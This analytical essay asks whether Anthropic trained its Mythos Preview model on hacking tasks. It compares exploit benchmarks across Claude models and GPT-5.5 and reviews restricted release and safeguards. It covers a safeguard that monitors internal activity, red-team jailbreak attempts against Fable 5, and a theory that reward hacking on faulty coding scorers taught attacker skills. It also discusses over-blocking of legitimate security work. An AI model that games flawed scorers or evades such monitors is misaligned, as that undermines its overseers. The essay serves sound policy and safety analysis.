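Beren Millidge, who works on training AI models, thinks instead that Mythos Preview was probably the first model that a company seriously trained, through reinforcement learning, to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. He has no inside information and calls his view highly speculative, but he gives three reasons. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of software to practise on. Anthropic already trained coding agents and tested its models' hacking for safety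 purposes, so it could have turned those tests into practice tasks with little effort. Mythos Preview also improved enormously at hacking, substantially at programming and less at most other things, which Millidge considers typical of targeted practice.

The first two reasons show only that Anthropic could easily have trained the model to hack. The pattern of improvement is better evidence, though an all-or-nothing test can make steady improvement look sudden. Millidge also wrote that Anthropic had never explicitly said where the skills came from, so he was apparently unaware of its denial.

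A third explanation, also speculative, would make both sides partly right. *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, by uberdavid, suggests that Anthropic trained the model very heavily on coding tasks, some of which had faulty scoring. A model that earns rewards by finding those faults gets practice in thinking like an attacker, even if nobody gave it a security task.

Anthropic's denial is narrow. A company could train a model to fix security bugs as part of its coding tasks and still truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to attack anything. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, dropped the word "explicitly" and reported that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

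Anthropic used firmer language about some of its later models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | What Anthropic said about training and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | It did not explicitly train the skills |
| Opus 4.7 | April | It experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" them |
| Opus 4.8 | May | It intentionally avoided training on cyber tasks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Nothing in the launch announcement |
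| Opus 5 | July | It intentionally avoided training on cyber tasks |

Anthropic made the statement about Opus 4.7 when it released that model, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It made the statements about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 together in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The omission in June is odd because *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) includes a denial that Anthropic explicitly trained those models for a task in designing gene-therapy viruses, but no such denial about hacking.

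Even the two accounts of Opus 5 differ slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says the company "did not deliberately train" it on cybersecurity tasks. This is weaker than saying the company intentionally avoided such tasks, which would require someone to look for them and take them out. A company that never looked for them could still accurately say it did not deliberately train on them.

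The system cards for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 describe the training data in almost identical general terms, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview's practice environments while monitoring its training, so it ought to have a list of them. Whether Mythos Preview practised hacking will remain disputed until someone independent reads that list. Nobody seriously disputes the statement about Opus 5, but it rests on Anthropic's word.

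### The same tests on different models

Four tests allow a reasonably direct comparison. Two concern exploits, working code that takes advantage of a flaw. In the Firefox test, a model gets 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of the browser into exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how many of 16 capabilities the model achieves on the way to full control. In OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic developed from a Google project of the same name, a model must find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software and then exploit it. In CyberGym, it must reproduce known flaws from a description.

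The figures are for models without safeguards.

| Model | Firefox: working exploits | ExploitBench: average out of 16 | OSS-Fuzz: flaw found / complete exploits | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 in several hundred | – | – | 74% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | – | – | 73.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 5.56 | 38.5% or 61.5% / 0 | 78.1% |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 10.14 | 79.4% / 4 | – |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 9.90 | 76.7% / 12 | 83.1% |
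| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 10.80 | 80.0% / 13 | 83.8% |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and, for the Mythos models, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's Firefox score comes from *Claude Opus 4.8 Tops The Intelligence Index Yet Mythos Dominates Hacking*, which took it from Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 has no row because it is Mythos 5 with safeguards that pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so it scores about the same as Opus 4.8.

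Two Anthropic cards give different success rates for Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, 38.5% and 61.5%. These add up to exactly 100%, so somebody probably confused the success rate with the failure rate. Opus 5 was about twice as good as Opus 4.8 if 38.5% is right, but less than a third better if 61.5% is right. An assessor with the raw results could find out in minutes which figure is correct.

### How large the Mythos jump was

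Mythos Preview's improvement in writing exploits was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. The individual tests still need careful reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges that nearly every successful Firefox attempt used the same two flaws, though the model still beat the older ones when Anthropic removed those flaws.

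Epoch AI found it much harder to say how far the model had improved at finding flaws. After Anthropic gave the model to software companies, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But those companies had also started spending far more on looking for flaws. The programmers who maintain curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

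The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

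Epoch AI also noticed that people had been comparing two versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much better, so something that happened between the two raised the ability considerably. That fits Millidge's theory, because reinforcement learning comes late in training, but it fits Anthropic's account equally well if the late training was in general programming. The list of tasks used in training between the two versions would probably show which explanation is right.

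### Whether leaving out the training made a difference

Opus 4.7 is the first case to check because Anthropic tried to reduce its hacking ability. It scored about a point lower than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, even though it was notably better at software engineering. This comparison uses Anthropic's revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic first reported 67%, which would make Opus 4.7 an improvement. A blogger, jcmunera, calls the ten-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview intentional, but that comparison is less fair because Mythos Preview is more capable overall and would have scored higher anyway.

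That is what we would expect if the effort had held hacking back a little. But a one-point change could also be noise, and another test suggests the opposite, so it is unknown whether the effort worked. In that test, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, had models attack copies of programs that manage cryptocurrency. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were the only models to break into one of the programs.

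Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are more informative because Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of both. Opus 5 came about two months after Opus 4.8. Between the two, working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 out of 250, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 out of 410 attempts. If Anthropic's statements are accurate, a developer can leave out cyber tasks and still end up with a model that is very good at hacking.

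This weakens Millidge's theory but doesn't refute it. He argued that general improvements bring modest gains and that a spike in one skill usually means targeted practice. Opus 5 had a spike without such practice, and it slightly beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview may still have had targeted practice, but its skill is no longer good evidence that it did.

However, Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models that it doesn't name. If a Mythos model wrote some of that data, Opus 5 could have picked up habits from it that help with hacking.

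It is harder to tell whether Opus 5 would have been even better at hacking with cyber tasks in its training. Mythos 5 is the obvious comparison. The two models find flaws about equally often, 79.4% of the time against 80.0%, but Mythos 5 produced many more working exploits. But AISI, which tested an early copy of Opus 5, judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly secured company networks from the inside. Opus 5 finished the 32-step attack in eight of ten attempts. On a newer simulated network with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

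Leaving out the tasks had no visible effect on finding flaws or attacking a weak network. It may have made Opus 5 worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but the two models also differ in other ways. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes part of this gap to the missing training, but also suspects that the model's size is key. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests it is smaller.

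Anthropic's statements also limit how much credit it can take for Opus 5 writing fewer Firefox exploits than Mythos Preview. If neither model had any cyber training, omitting it from Opus 5 can't explain the gap. Anthropic hasn't claimed that it does, so it hasn't contradicted itself. But anyone who praises the company for making Opus 5 safer by omitting cyber training is implying that Mythos Preview had some, and is therefore doubting what Anthropic said about that model.

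The September versions don't resolve this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 at hacking and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on the Firefox, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitBench tests, but its higher scores could come from size, general training, hacking practice or some combination of them. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which Anthropic repeated the last stage of Opus 5's training from a saved copy, with cyber tasks added.

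### What Anthropic could have foreseen

When Anthropic planned Mythos Preview, it had every reason to expect the model to be better at hacking than Opus 4.6, so this kind of ability was foreseeable. AISI had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, when they could barely do beginners' exercises. Anthropic's own 2025 research had found that the amount successive models could steal in simulated attacks on cryptocurrency programs was doubling about every 1.1 months.

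The size of the jump was harder to predict. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded at writing exploits by itself, and extending Epoch AI's trend line would have put Mythos Preview's ability in about November 2026, not April. That is a fair excuse for being surprised by the date, although if Millidge is right, Anthropic wasn't surprised. It doesn't excuse being unprepared, because a company that expects an ability within the year should be testing for it during training.

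By late February, early signs in training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. In March, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but readers couldn't have known that its successor was already in use inside the company. Anthropic may not yet have tested the new model's hacking ability. The date of the first such test would show whether the company could have warned software makers sooner.

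Anthropic knew before release how capable the model was at hacking. Its security team had spent about a month using the model to find flaws, and staff with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. The company restricted the release because of these results. Anthropic notes that its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction.

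Anthropic can't use surprise as an excuse for the later models. It said in April that general improvements in coding and reasoning had produced the hacking skill. If it believed this, it had to expect Opus 5 to gain the skill too, with or without cyber tasks in its training. The company seems to have accepted this, since it gave Opus 5 safeguards close to those on Fable 5.

### Safer ways to train and release the model

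Opus 5 is decent evidence that leaving cyber tasks out of training does little to make a model less useful. Anthropic made it the default model for its most expensive individual subscription, and it beat every other model on several tests of programming and office work. But the precaution isn't worth much if it does very little to limit hacking ability, and Opus 5 could still take over a simulated company network.

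It is therefore unknown whether Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview more safely, because the answer depends on how it trained the model, which is disputed. If Millidge is right and the company included many hacking exercises, it could have dropped them with little loss and probably ended up with a model somewhat worse at writing exploits. If Anthropic is right, there were no exercises to drop, and it would have had to hold back programming ability in general, which would have removed most of what customers pay for.

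Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which was a safer alternative whichever account is true. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It provided $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source projects. The purpose was to let defenders repair their systems before other companies had similar models, which Cheng and colleagues expected to be widely available within six to twelve months of May 2026. Even Millidge, who thinks other developers could copy the skill fairly easily, commends the project for using Anthropic's brief lead.

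The restriction doesn't reduce the danger inside Anthropic, or the danger if someone steals the weights. It also leaves the company to decide when a model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic defined the two hacking levels in its compliance framework and also decided that Mythos 5 belongs in the lower one, for models that still depend on people to carry out large operations. That decision is defensible, because AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended.

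### What defenders gained

Project Glasswing's partners mostly liked the model. According to Epoch AI's review, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These are customers' impressions, and the companies were using free credits.

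Epoch AI thinks the model helped defenders most clearly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Both abilities depend partly on its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This is a good argument against simply removing the skill. A tool that only finds possible flaws leaves people to check each one, and those people were already the bottleneck. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

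Exploitation skill has been shown to help defenders, but people dispute how many more flaws they found than they would have by spending the same money on an older model. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw after someone has pointed to the right code is much easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's claim doesn't settle the dispute either.

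### What ordinary users lost

Fable 5's safeguards against hacking work in two steps. One system monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. During ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

Anthropic says that safeguards of all kinds interrupt fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions, and admits that some of those requests are harmless. Some customers can be interrupted far more often than this average. If one customer in twenty did only security work and the safeguards stopped all of it, the average would be 5%, but those customers could not use the new model at all. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* quotes an Anthropic manager, Dianne Penn, who said that a student asking for help finding flaws in some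 code would get a refusal from Fable 5 and an answer from Opus 4.8.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends this arrangement. He argues that customers were never going to get an unrestricted Mythos, so the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. That is right as far as most customers are concerned. It is less comforting for a small hospital's security staff, who need exactly the part that Anthropic held back. They can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some restrictions for approved professionals, but only on the Opus models.

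Anthropic expects Opus 5's safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It lets everyone use Opus 5 to find flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still blocks requests to write exploits, and requests to find flaws in programs whose source code the user doesn't have, because attackers are more likely to need that. This is a sensible compromise, since programmers checking their own work almost always have the source code and people attacking a commercial product often don't. It is imperfect because attackers can still read the source code of open-source software.

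The strength of Fable 5's safeguards at launch is disputed. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would defeat the safeguards completely and found none, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The model was withdrawn over American export controls and returned a few weeks later with stronger safeguards against hacking, according to The Verge's *Anthropic releases Opus 5 with ‘close’ to Fable 5’s capabilities*.

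### OpenAI's comparable models

The risk that Mythos Preview added depends on what attackers could already get. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to it on some tests. AISI put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on expert tasks, at 71.4% to 68.6%. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, GPT-5.5 wrote 120 working exploits and Mythos Preview wrote 157. GPT-5.5 was better at attacking the core of an operating system, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

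Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. Sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. Some of their comparisons used the weaker early copy of Mythos Preview, and others used tests easier than ExploitBench, on which both models scored near the maximum.

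Mythos Preview was therefore better at writing exploits than anything on general sale. We don't know how many more successful attacks a general release would have caused. No catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, but that is weak evidence about a better model. It is also weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was harmless, because victims seldom learn which tools an attacker used.

### The findings and the missing records

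This evidence would be of little use to a court. A negligence claim would need an injured person and proof that a training choice caused the injury, and benchmark scores supply neither. The AI Office in Brussels is better placed to act because it can ask Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, which provides the models in Europe, for its training documentation.

The public evidence is not enough for an assessor to either fault or clear the way Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. The decision to restrict the model is easier to defend. Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts that Anthropic could establish from its own files.

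| Question | Finding | Mark | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does responsibility begin at training? | Yes, because Anthropic controlled the data, tasks and rewards | Established | None needed |
| Did Mythos Preview practise hacking? | Anthropic denies explicit training; Millidge suspects it | Disputed | List of practice environments, with task counts and scoring rules |
| Was Opus 5's training free of hacking material? | Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks, but another model may have passed on the skill | Unknown | The same list for Opus 5, and the source of its synthetic data |
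| What gave Mythos Preview its skill? | Much of the skill arrived late in training, from general programming, hacking practice or both | Disputed | Hacking tests on saved copies, and the tasks used between them |
| Did leaving out cyber tasks weaken Opus 5? | No visible effect on finding flaws; perhaps some on writing exploits | Unknown | A repeat of the last training stage with the tasks added |
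| Did the effort to weaken Opus 4.7 work? | Its scores barely differ from Opus 4.6's | Unknown | Scores for a version trained without that effort |
| Was better hacking foreseeable? | Yes, from the trend and from Anthropic's own research | Established | None needed |
| Was so large a jump foreseeable? | It came about seven months early | Unknown | Dated forecasts, capability targets and the first hacking tests |
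| Could Anthropic have trained Mythos Preview more safely? | Only if there were hacking tasks to drop | Unknown | The environment list, and small-scale tests without those tasks |
| Did defenders benefit? | Yes, from better checking; the gain in finding flaws is unclear | Disputed | Flaws found per dollar by Mythos Preview and an older model on the same software |
| Did Mythos Preview add risk beyond GPT-5.5? | It wrote better exploits, but the effect on real attacks is unclear | Unknown | Both companies' records of attempted misuse |
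| What did the safeguards cost legitimate users? | Security workers lost the most | Unknown | Share of harmless security requests that Fable 5 blocked |
| Can anyone demand the training records? | Yes, the AI Office can | Established | None needed |
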